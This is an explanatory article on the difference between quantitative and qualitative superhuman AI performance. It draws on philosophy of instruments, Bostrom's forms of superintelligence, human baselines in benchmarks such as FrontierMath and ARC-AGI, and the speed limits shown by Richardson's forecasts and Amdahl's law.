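# Quantitative and qualitative superhuman AI performance

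## Microscopes, calculators and two ways of exceeding human ability

In artificial intelligence (AI), superhuman performance means doing a task better than people do. A system may either do what people already do, but faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, or do something that no person can do at all. Tools differed in this way long before computers, as the calculator and the microscope show.

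A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers instantly. A person with pencil and paper can do the same, but needs sixty-four single-digit multiplications and a long series of additions, and may well make a mistake. The calculator is faster and more reliable at a task children learn in school.

The microscope, by contrast, revealed things that people could not see at all without it. Robert Hooke, an English natural philosopher, published *Micrographia* in 1665, with large engravings of a flea and of the tiny compartments in a slice of cork, which he named cells. A flea is visible to the naked eye, though the bristles on its legs are not. In the following decade Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft who made his own lenses, found living creatures in drops of water. Nobody had seen them before, and longer looking, sharper eyesight or training would not have made them visible.

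An AI system has a *quantitative advantage* when it does a task that people can do, but faster, with fewer errors, over more data or in more copies at once. It has a *qualitative advantage* when it does a task that people cannot do even with more time, more colleagues, ordinary tools and teaching. Both definitions require a *human baseline*, meaning the people, time, tools and training used for comparison. Changing the baseline can turn a quantitative advantage into a qualitative one, or the reverse.

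Software that turns recorded speech into text has a quantitative advantage, because a typist can do the same job but needs several hours for each hour of talk. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, is a better candidate for a qualitative advantage. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does in the body, and AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. No biologist can work out where each atom will end up just by reading a sequence of several hundred amino acids. Biologists can find the shape by experiment, for instance by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, but this may take months or years. AlphaFold's advantage is therefore mostly speed when compared with a laboratory that can run such experiments, but it is qualitative when compared with people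 who have only the sequence to work from.

### What a trained model is

Unlike the calculator, whose rules of arithmetic engineers wrote down, the speech software and AlphaFold are trained models. Nobody wrote down the rules AlphaFold uses to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Its developers set up a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and ran it on proteins whose shapes biologists had already worked out. After each batch of examples, a training procedure measured how far the function's outputs were from the right answers and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these adjustments, the developers froze the numbers and gave the model new inputs. A language model is trained similarly. Most of its training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, and further training then rewards useful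 answers and correct solutions.

Trained models also differ from computer simulations, which scientists have used since the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) explains that a simulation usually starts from established theory, such as the equations for the motion of air, which the computer then works through. Scientists tend to use machine learning when they do not know the causal relations, or when there may be none.

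### Three ways to extend a person

Philosophers of science were classifying instruments by what they do for their users well before current AI systems existed. The best-known scheme comes from Paul Humphreys, whose *Extending Ourselves* (2004) compared computers to instruments. Instruments had given people access to more of the physical world, and computers had expanded the mathematics they could apply to it. Humphreys concluded that human abilities are no longer the ultimate standard of correctness.

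Alvarado (2020) describes the scheme's three kinds of extension in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, a doctoral thesis with Humphreys on its examining committee.

*Extrapolation* stretches an ability that people already have. Spectacles would be a modest case.

*Conversion* changes something one sense can perceive into a form another sense can perceive. Alvarado's example is a musician playing from a score, which turns marks on paper into sound.

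*Augmentation* gives people access to features of the world that they are "not naturally equipped to detect in their original form". A Geiger counter would be an example, since people cannot sense radioactivity and the counter turns it into clicks. Augmentation mostly works by conversion, so one device can belong to several kinds.

Here is how five devices fall out, with what people could manage if they had to do without each.

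| Device | Kind of extension | Without the device |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Extrapolation of arithmetic | People get the same answer, slowly and with slips |
| Light microscope | Extrapolation of sight | Microbes stay invisible from any distance |
| Optical telescope | Extrapolation of sight | A traveller could in principle go and look |
| Radio telescope | Conversion, and arguably augmentation | No human sense picks up radio waves |
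| Computer simulation | Extrapolation of analysis, plus conversion of numbers into pictures | People can do each step by hand, but seldom the whole |

The calculator and the microscope both count as extrapolation, even though they give different kinds of advantage. Humphreys classifies devices by the human ability they build on, while the distinction between quantitative and qualitative advantage depends on whether people could have reached the result without the device. Leeuwenhoek's lens built on ordinary eyesight but showed things that ordinary eyesight never would. Conversion need not give any advantage at all. For example, software that reads a page aloud turns print into sound, which a person can also do.

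Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who holds that science should commit itself only to what people can observe, treats telescopes and microscopes differently, although both are tubes with lenses. *Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon, 2014) explains that van Fraassen counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because a person who was close enough would see them with the naked eye, whereas nobody could see a microbe that way from any distance. On this reasoning, a telescope pointed at Jupiter is a substitute for travelling there, so its advantage looks quantitative in principle, even though nobody could make the trip in 1610 or can make it now.

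Van Fraassen goes further and doubts that a microscope extends sight at all. He compares it to whatever makes a rainbow, which everyone present can see and photograph even though there is no coloured arch out there. A microscope likewise produces an image that everyone can see, and van Fraassen would suspend judgement on whether the objects that seem to be in it are real. Realists reply that the microscope is a window, if an imperfect one. Toon offers them a thought experiment about a Martian with the optics of a microscope built into its head. People would surely say that the Martian sees microbes. A scientist at a bench differs only in having the lenses outside the skull, and it is hard to see why that should matter, so the scientist sees microbes too.

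The argument is neat, but it relies on an intuition about Martians, and van Fraassen's standing reply to such thought experiments is that "observable" means observable to humans as they are. The dispute matters less for comparing performance than it seems to. Whether a microscope is a window onto tiny objects or produces images much as rain produces rainbows, it gives its user something that nobody gets with the naked eye. Trust in the images is a separate matter, and it came largely from checks that did not depend on any one lens.

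### Arithmetic that nobody has time for

Computer simulation is the hardest of the five to classify. A simulation divides a continuous process into small steps and calculates them one after another, which lets scientists study equations they cannot solve with algebra. A weather forecasting program, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses only arithmetic to update the wind, temperature and moisture in each box, a few minutes of weather at a time.

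The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a much smaller example, a way of estimating π. Someone drops small objects at random onto a square with a circle that just fits inside it, and counts the share that land in the circle. That share tends towards π/4, the ratio of the circle's area to the square's, so four times the share is an estimate of π.

A person can do this with grains of rice, but the estimate improves slowly. After N drops its typical error is about 1.64/√N, so each further correct digit requires a hundred times as many drops. An error of around 0.01 takes about 27,000 drops, which is a working day at one per second. An error of around 0.0001 takes about 270 million, or eight and a half years without sleep. A computer does it in seconds. A child could do each step, but nobody would sit through the whole run. A weather forecast needs vastly more arithmetic and has a deadline.

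Humphreys leaned towards the view that a device like this only speeds people up, rather than giving them something new. As Alvarado reports the view, computers solve problems that defeat people by calculating faster, without offering a new way of doing mathematics. They extrapolate and convert, but Humphreys was not persuaded that they augment.

Alvarado thinks this is somewhat misguided. New ways of representing things have opened up areas of knowledge before, and the thesis gives two examples: the notation of calculus and the statistical idea of an average. Neural networks, the layered functions inside most trained models, might do the same. These are good precedents, but people invented both and can learn them from a textbook, whereas a network's way of representing its data is in its weights, usually in a form that nobody can read off. The precedents make it plausible that a new representation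 can give people new knowledge, but they do not settle whether people can gain that knowledge when the representation belongs to a machine.

There is a similar disagreement about AI tools in general. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders*, hold that AI can carry human thinking towards totally new capabilities. Alvarado's later paper *AI as an Epistemic Technology* objects that their examples all seem to be enhanced versions of abilities people already have. In the terms used here, Hernández-Orallo and Vold claim a qualitative advantage for the person with the tool, and Alvarado finds only quantitative advantages in their examples. Alvarado's paper also suggests in a note that if an artificial system can itself be a knower, then perhaps the tool augments the system rather than its users, a possibility that hardly arose in the older debate about instruments.

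### An instrument leaves the judging to its user

The comparison with instruments starts to fail here. Suppose a pathologist puts a slice of tissue under a microscope. The lenses enlarge the cells. A visitor looking through it sees pink and purple blobs, while the pathologist uses years of training to decide whether the cells are cancerous.

Calculators depend on their users in the same way. Brey (2000), in *Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, credits a calculation to the person and the device together, because somebody has to know which operations to perform and in what order. *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* similarly attributes a significant part of the success in the normal use of scientific instruments to the user's own thinking, which the technology supports.

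Given enough slides labelled by pathologists, developers can train an image model to take over the pathologist's part and classify a slide as "malignant" or "benign", with a probability attached. Like a microscope joined to a calculator, the model both measures and processes. *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019) identifies this combination as what separates computational systems from earlier ways of representing the world. These systems do both with quantities too large for people to tabulate, too fine to perceive and too complex to analyse.

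An *agent*, an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, takes over still more. Ordinary software runs the model, usually a language model, in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes an action, such as a search, a sum or a short program. The software performs the action and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit. When an agent uses a calculator, it fills the role that Brey reserved for the skilled human user, because the model selects the operations and their order.

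However good a microscope is, it is useful only as far as its user understands what it shows. A system that also judges is not limited in this way, but it lacks the safeguard of a person who must interpret every image and may notice that something is wrong with one. People also have difficulty following what such a system did. In a review of *Extending Ourselves*, the philosopher Thagard describes what Humphreys called epistemic opacity, in which a computation runs too fast for people to follow in detail or no explicit procedure links its inputs to its outputs. A simulation is usually opaque because of its speed, while a trained model tends to be opaque for both reasons.

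Humphreys anticipated some of this. In a passage quoted in Durán's *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019), Humphreys argues that a theory of knowledge centred only on people no longer suits a growing number of sciences, because there are now "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that, for Humphreys, instruments had already displaced people from the centre of scientific perception, and computation might do the same for how scientists represent and reason about the world. Humphreys also described a milder, "hybrid" situation, in which people work alongside machines and translate the relevant parts of a computation into terms they can use. Most scientific work with AI still needs some such translation for people to make sense of the results.

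Collins argues that people and devices are not on a par even in actions as simple as doing a calculation or accepting an instrument's reading, because only people live in the language communities where knowledge is made. Language models complicate this distinction somewhat, since they learn from those communities' writing. But the argument is mainly about what it takes to know something. Whether a judgment about a microscope slide is correct is a separate question, and one can often answer it by finding out what happened to the patient.

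### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Everything so far has concerned single tasks. A system that beats people at multiplication may be useless for anything else. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) uses the word "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few fields, and its two examples are the pocket calculator and the protein-folding predictor. Both are savants, although people can do the calculator's work and cannot do the predictor's, so how widely a system exceeds people and in what way it exceeds them are separate questions.

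The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. To such a mind the outside world would seem extremely slow.

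A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing system. It does best on work that divides into parts that different members can do at the same time. Adding members or organising them better can improve it.

A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however fast or slow it runs. Bostrom illustrates the idea with the gap between humans and other animals. A quality superintelligence need not be better or faster than people at what they already do.

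Speed and numbers are large quantitative advantages, and quality superintelligence is a general qualitative advantage. Collective intelligence does not fit this division perfectly. The reading-group guide suggests that it may be less a separate way of being better than a means to the other two, since a well-organised group might work faster or do better work. Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so the differences between them would matter less in the long run than at the start.

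The definition of quality superintelligence contains the words "in practice", and what humans can do in practice depends on which humans are considered, how long they have, and what they may use. A teaching hospital can diagnose a rare disease that a village without a doctor cannot. A mathematician who fails to find a proof in an afternoon may find it in three years.

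## Which humans AI is compared with, and with how much time, help and training

Whether an AI system counts as superhuman depends on which people it is compared with and the conditions they worked under. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same 960 questions about images, each with two possible answers. They compared the same model answers with human answers given under two conditions. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 67 percent right, and 13 of the 20 models did better. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81 percent right, and only 6 models did better.

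Few researchers report such conditions. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind and found that 52 gave no human score and only one mentioned a time limit for the people who took the test. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the human comparisons on earlier tests of language understanding were so flawed that they showed neither that language models were superhuman nor that people were still ahead.

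### Four comparisons

To find out what kind of advantage a system has, one can ask four questions about the people it outperformed.

- *More time:* would a person match the system with days or years instead of minutes?
- *More colleagues:* would a group match it by dividing the work or pooling their answers?
- *Ordinary tools:* would a person match it with paper, a library, a calculator or the usual instruments of the trade?
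- *Teaching:* would a person match it after learning its method?

If an AI's advantage disappears under one of these comparisons, it is quantitative in that respect, and if it remains under all four, it is qualitative. The comparisons also need to be combined, because a person might fail a task with only an extra month or only a course in statistics, but succeed with both.

Most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, however long they have, because they lose track of the intermediate results. With pencil and paper, the school method takes a hundred single-digit multiplications and the addition of ten rows, perhaps ten minutes' work. Ten people could each write one row, and an eleventh could add the rows. Two people could also each do the whole calculation and compare answers to catch mistakes.

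The product of two ten-digit numbers may have twenty digits, too many for a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. But a person can still use the calculator by splitting each number into two five-digit parts, multiplying the parts in four steps, and adding the results with the right number of zeros. People can also learn a version of the method computers use, which is to multiply by shifting and adding in binary. They write the two numbers at the top of two columns, then repeatedly double one and halve the other, dropping any remainder. The answer is the sum of the numbers in the doubling column that stand beside odd numbers in the halving column. Two ten-digit numbers need at most thirty-three doublings. With paper and ten minutes, people can therefore match the computer in everything except speed and freedom from slips.

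The test needs two limits. Ordinary tools cannot include the system itself, or people could match it by asking it for the answer. "More time" has to mean time that people could actually spend. Running a trained model is only arithmetic, so with unlimited time a person could learn the procedure and work through it by hand, and no computer program would ever have a qualitative advantage. But a model that uses a trillion weights for every word needs roughly two trillion arithmetic steps per word, which would take a person more than sixty thousand years at one step a second.

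### Practice, colleagues and tools in real tests

Published comparisons rarely cover all four questions, but several show what one of them can do to a result.

Practice made a large difference to human scores in Atari video games, which AI researchers used as a standard test in the 2010s. They often called a program superhuman if it outscored a human reference. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) objected that this reference was a beginner's score. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the beginner scores 100, Rainbow, a leading program, had a median score of about 200 across the games, while the median human world record was about 4,400. Record holders have unusual ability as well as practice, so training doesn't explain all of their lead over the beginner, but Rainbow was still far below the best human play.

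OpenAI's o4-mini, a leading model at the time, did better than the average human team in a 2025 mathematics competition, but worse than all the teams combined. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the competition, which the research institute held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, worked for four and a half hours on 23 questions from FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. The teams could use the internet but not generative AI. o4-mini solved 22 percent of the questions, and the average team solved 19 percent. Counting every question that at least one team got right, the teams together solved 35 percent, including every question that o4-mini solved.

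The pooled figure somewhat favors people, because it counts eight human attempts at each question and one by the model. But the time limit put people at a disadvantage. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and Epoch AI thought that people might have improved substantially with more time.

Models have since far exceeded these scores. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's model had reached 87 percent on the three tiers that made up the original set. Epoch AI's highest estimate for humans on that set, which pooled all eight teams' results, was 52 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its newer model scored 98 percent on a still harder fourth tier. Models are now well ahead of a team working for an afternoon. However, mathematicians wrote these questions and supplied the answers, so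 the test can show a very large quantitative advantage but not the ability to solve problems that no human can.

People can score poorly on a test because they lack a simple tool, such as a zoom button. Kang and colleagues used a test called V\*, which asks about small details in large images. Its creators reported human accuracy of about 99 percent, but Kang's participants scored 61 percent at best, even with only two answers to choose from. This was probably because many details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

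Tools also complicate a more recent result. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent by September. At its highest setting, the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

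The median person was one of about 500 members of the public. The organisers had not selected them for skill at puzzles, and they had no notepad. Practised players with a notepad might need fewer moves. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. The best score with simpler software, which kept only the notes the model chose to write, was 62.7 percent.

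### What the answer costs

The four comparisons leave out cost, which can also change whether an AI counts as superhuman. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes how well a system performs from how much effort it needs. Its main example is the December 2024 result of OpenAI's o3 model on the first ARC-AGI test, a series of puzzles with coloured grids.

o3 solved 87.5 percent of 100 puzzles. It did so by attempting each one 1,024 times and choosing the best option, which took 5.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. The post compares this to writing *War and Peace* 5,700 times. It puts the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), using later prices, puts it at $4,560. People did the puzzles for about $5 each.

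o3 scored higher than average online workers, who got about 64 percent, but lower than two testers described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Those testers scored 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved every puzzle. The comparison is rough because the sets of puzzles differed. On equal budgets, o3 would have done much worse relative to people, because $4,560 would have paid for about 900 human attempts at a single puzzle.

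That gap has narrowed. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817 and covered 55 games, the number *Schema* (2026) gives for the set, so each game cost about $340. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra still cost around twenty times as much as a person, but this time it also did better than the typical person.

### Levels measured against skilled adults

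Anyone defining advanced AI has to answer the same questions. In an influential early attempt, *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) graded systems by performance and by generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper's performance levels are listed below, with examples of systems that do only one kind of task.

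| Level | Threshold | Narrow example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

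A model's rating depends heavily on who counts as "skilled adults." The LessWrong post discusses CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on X-rays and did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so among all adults CheXNet would easily reach the 99th percentile and count as Exceptional. Among radiologists it would be near the 75th and count only as Competent. A single radiologist who still beat the model would also keep it out of the top level, which raises the post's question of whether it should become superhuman when that person retires or dies.

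Morris and colleagues put both kinds of advantage in their top level, which includes Stockfish, a program for chess, which people also play, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes from sequences, a task people cannot do unaided. They reasoned that a system with a skill people lack outperforms all humans by definition. Their examples of such skills are reading thoughts from brain signals, making "oracular" predictions from large volumes of data, and communicating with animals by finding patterns in their sounds and movements.

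The four comparisons give different results for these examples. Statisticians also make predictions from data, and with more time and colleagues they could use more of it, so AI's advantage in oracular prediction may be largely quantitative. Zoologists have worked out the meaning of some animal calls, but nobody knows how many more they could work out with more time and recordings. Reading thoughts from raw brain signals is the best candidate for a qualitative advantage, because people given a brain scanner still cannot read its output as sentences.

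Choosing a human baseline is also a problem when measuring generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the scheme for treating systems as either narrow or general, and propose five levels of generality instead. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not general intelligences, since their abilities cover only the tasks that fit within human experience. On that view, a system that matched people at everything they do could still be far from general.

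### Tens of thousands of experts and ten years

Morris and colleagues compared systems with individuals but left open whether those individuals should have tools, which they thought might depend on the task. A self-driving car, for instance, would need to be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be driving.

A later Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. At a minimum, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010 (200,000 person-years of work for 20,000 experts).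 It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

The comparison specifies a date because people can do more with better instruments, software and education. A system that outperforms everybody today might not outperform the same people with equipment from ten years later. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it. Limiting the experts to ten years and to 2010 technology rules this out. It also rules out running a modern model by hand, since ten thousand people each doing one step a second around the clock for ten years would produce one or two words.

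This definition gives people time, colleagues, tools and expertise, which is close to combining the four comparisons, but it does not include teaching the experts the system's own method. A system could therefore meet the definition by finding an argument that tens of thousands of people had missed but that any of them could follow and reuse once they saw it. Nobody can run this comparison as an experiment, so the closest real evidence comes from problems that whole research fields have failed to solve over decades.

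Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter alternative, "human obsolescence", under which a system would be superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against it partly because people can use AI to raise their own abilities, which could make the standard much harder to meet. They also thought the name would be misleading, because it would still take people to get results from the system that people find useful.

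### A score with no people in it

Researchers can also try to measure intelligence without a human baseline. Genewein and colleagues use as a reference point the Legg-Hutter score, named after two of those colleagues, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The score is a system's average reward over every task that a computer program could set, with more weight on simpler tasks. In each task, the system acts, sees what happens and receives rewards. A task is simpler if a shorter program can generate it, and each extra binary digit in the shortest such program halves the task's weight.

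Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues use the score as an ideal to reason with. It puts all systems on one continuous scale, up to a best possible agent that no computer could fully implement. People would be somewhere on that scale, but the definition doesn't specify where, and no point on it separates one kind of intelligence from another.

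An average can also hide whether a system's advantage over people is quantitative or qualitative. Suppose people score 50 out of 100 on each of nine equally weighted tasks and 0 on a tenth that they cannot do at all. One system scores 60 on the nine and 0 on the tenth. Another scores 50 on the nine and 90 on the tenth. Both average 54, although only the second can do something that people cannot. The continuous scale therefore does not refute the distinction, which appears only when systems are compared with people task by task.

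### Knowledge and reasoning scored separately

In *How to Measure the Intelligence of Large Language Models?*, Körber, Wehrli and Irrgang (2024) proposed replacing a single score with separate tests for quantitative and qualitative intelligence. They define quantitative intelligence as a model's store of information and its ability to find and recombine it, much like a person's knowledge. They define qualitative intelligence as the ability to analyse, judge and draw conclusions, including from material that was not in the training data.

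Körber and colleagues suggested measuring knowledge with hundreds of thousands of factual questions, from primary school to university level, since a model does not get tired or bored. Existing tests mixed knowledge with reasoning. For example, MMLU, a widely used test with almost 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, did not separate recalling a fact from solving a problem. Reasoning was harder to test because developers often did not disclose their training data, so outsiders could not be sure that a problem was new to the model. Körber and colleagues expected language models to exceed people easily in knowledge but to stay on a comparable scale in reasoning, because their training relies on human text.

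When Epoch AI designed its mathematics competition, its staff knew that the models had read far more mathematics than any participant, so they chose questions that needed little background or suited the specialists taking part. o4-mini and the human teams scored about the same on these questions. Epoch AI thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full set of questions, which had not been adjusted in this way.

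Separate scores help identify where a model's success comes from, but they measure something different from the four comparisons. Better reasoning can be a purely quantitative advantage, as when a model reaches in a minute a conclusion that a person would reach in a week. People with a library and a few specialists may likewise be able to match a model's knowledge. To classify either advantage as quantitative or qualitative, researchers have to compare the model with people who have that time and those resources.

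### An objection to the word "superhuman"

Some critics reject the comparison itself. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes challenging Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, at a machine learning conference in September 2023. Vallor asked how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. In Vallor's account, Bengio interrupted with "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" and then asked why a silicon machine could not perform any computation that a brain does. Bengio later returned to the question in a more conciliatory tone.

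The reply concerns what machines could do in principle, whereas Vallor's objection was about existing systems and what people mean by "superhuman". Vallor accepts that brains might turn out to do some kind of biological computation. Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor answers that this treats being human as a matter of completing tasks. If beating people at a task were enough, Vallor argues, then Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War, was already superhuman. Vallor adds that people don't call cheetahs superhuman for outrunning them, and that Superman counts as superhuman because he also loves, grieves and doubts.

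Vallor is right that the word "superhuman" suggests more than the tests measure. Her objection also applies to qualitative advantages, since a rocket can do something no person can and is not superhuman. But a claim about superhuman *performance* can be true of a system that has no inner life. Colossus broke codes faster than people could, and one can ask how many codebreakers it would have taken to match its speed.

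The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of tasks. Vallor's examples of intelligent behaviour include playing with a child and making a work of art, and treating either as a search for the most efficient solution misses the point of doing it. Such activities have no agreed score, so they rarely appear in benchmarks. A system can therefore outperform people on every test in use without anyone having compared it with people at these activities.

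## Speed: when faster work becomes a new ability, and what limits it

Speed is the simplest kind of quantitative advantage, and under a deadline it can determine whether a task is possible. Colossus, the codebreaking computer in Vallor's example, did only what human codebreakers could have done with enough time. But a decoded attack order is of little use once the attack is over.

### Why computers can outpace brains

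Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send electrical pulses and need a moment to recover after each one. Bostrom gives their peak rate as about 200 pulses a second. A transistor, the basic switch of a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. Signals also travel more slowly along nerves, at up to about 120 metres a second, than through a glass fibre between two processors, where light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second.

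*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this gap to estimate how much faster than a person a computer could think. It assumes that the fastest neurons fire a hundred times a second, so a transistor that switches a billion times a second switches ten million times per pulse. If a computer needed a thousand switches, one after another, to reproduce the effect of a single pulse, it could still reproduce 10,000 pulses while a neuron fires once, and so could think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

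The figure of a thousand is meant to be generous, but it covers only the effect of a pulse and leaves out the calculation that determines whether the neuron fires. The paper suggests that this calculation is unlikely to take well over a thousand switches in a row, because brains do most of their computing in parallel. If it took a million, the advantage would shrink to a factor of ten. The estimate also leaves open how many transistors such a machine would need and how they would be arranged.

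Existing models run much more slowly than this. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece has to be computed through all the model's layers in order. A model that writes 100 words a second is about forty times as fast as a person talking, but this overstates its advantage if it needs more words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

Bostrom considers much larger factors. At 10,000 times human speed, a mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do eight million hours of thinking in an eight-hour working day. That is about 900 years of thinking without sleep, or 4,000 years at an office worker's 2,000 hours a year. The value of those years depends on the mind, since a dog thinking for 900 years would probably achieve little. Waiting would also take longer from the mind's perspective. At a million times human speed, waiting twelve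 hours for a bacterial culture to grow would be like waiting nearly 1,400 years.

### Forecasts that arrive after the weather

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, tried to calculate the weather before there were electronic computers. *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922) describes his method, an early form of the box-by-box calculation in modern forecasting programs. As a trial, he calculated by hand how pressure and wind over a small part of central Europe would change during six hours of 20 May 1910. Even for this small area, the calculation took about six weeks, roughly 170 times as long as the period it covered.

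More people would have helped, since they could work on different boxes at the same time. Richardson imagined a hall of human calculators, each responsible for part of the globe, and estimated that 64,000 of them could just keep pace with the weather. A useful forecast has to arrive before the weather does, so it would have needed far more people.

The trial forecast was also badly wrong. Richardson calculated that the pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals, when in fact it hardly changed. A rise that large is about the difference between normal air pressure and the pressure at the centre of the strongest typhoon on record. Peter Lynch, an Irish meteorologist, later traced the error to small imbalances in the starting data, and got a realistic forecast from the same method after smoothing them. Greater speed alone would not have corrected the forecast. But someone who can make an attempt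 in a second instead of six weeks can try thousands of variations in a day, and so has far more chances to find such a mistake.

In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney used simplified equations to make 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the computer could just keep up with the weather. In 2008 Peter and Owen Lynch repeated these forecasts on a mobile phone in less than a second each.

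A deadline limits how much time the "more time" comparison can allow. People with pencils can't finish Richardson's calculation by tomorrow morning, so the computer has a qualitative advantage over them at forecasting, though only a quantitative one at arithmetic.

Some deadlines are too short for extra people to help. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in the second or so that a driver takes to react, and adding more drivers would not shorten that time. A system that reacts in a tenth of a second starts braking 25 metres earlier.

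### Trained weather models

Trained models have recently made weather forecasting faster again. Conventional programs simulate the physics of the atmosphere in steps of a few minutes. A trained model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over several hours, then applies that step repeatedly.

In July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began daily use of an AI system that produces a range of forecasts from slightly different starting points. The centre reported that the AI system ran more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system, used about a thousandth of the energy, and was up to 20 percent more accurate on some measures. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, released that November, makes a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. In the company's tests, it was more accurate than the previous model for 99.9 percent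 of the combinations of weather variable and forecast length.

The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model that makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 percent of the computing power of its conventional counterpart. The first version of the new model predicted hurricane strength less accurately than the conventional one.

Compared with the supercomputers meteorologists already use, the new models have a quantitative advantage. They also rely on slower work, because their training data come largely from physics-based reconstructions of past weather and each forecast has to wait for the latest observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations.

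### The part that stays slow

Most projects mix thinking with waiting, and a faster mind shortens only the thinking. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the equivalent point about computers with several processors in 1967. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and *s* the factor by which thinking speeds up. If the project used to take one unit of time, the thinking part shrinks from *f* to *f/s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. So:

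overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f/s*)

If a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 waiting for results, making the thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the 90 days to a little over two hours. The 10 days of waiting remain, so the whole project goes about ten times faster. No further increase in thinking speed can make the project more than ten times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
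|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

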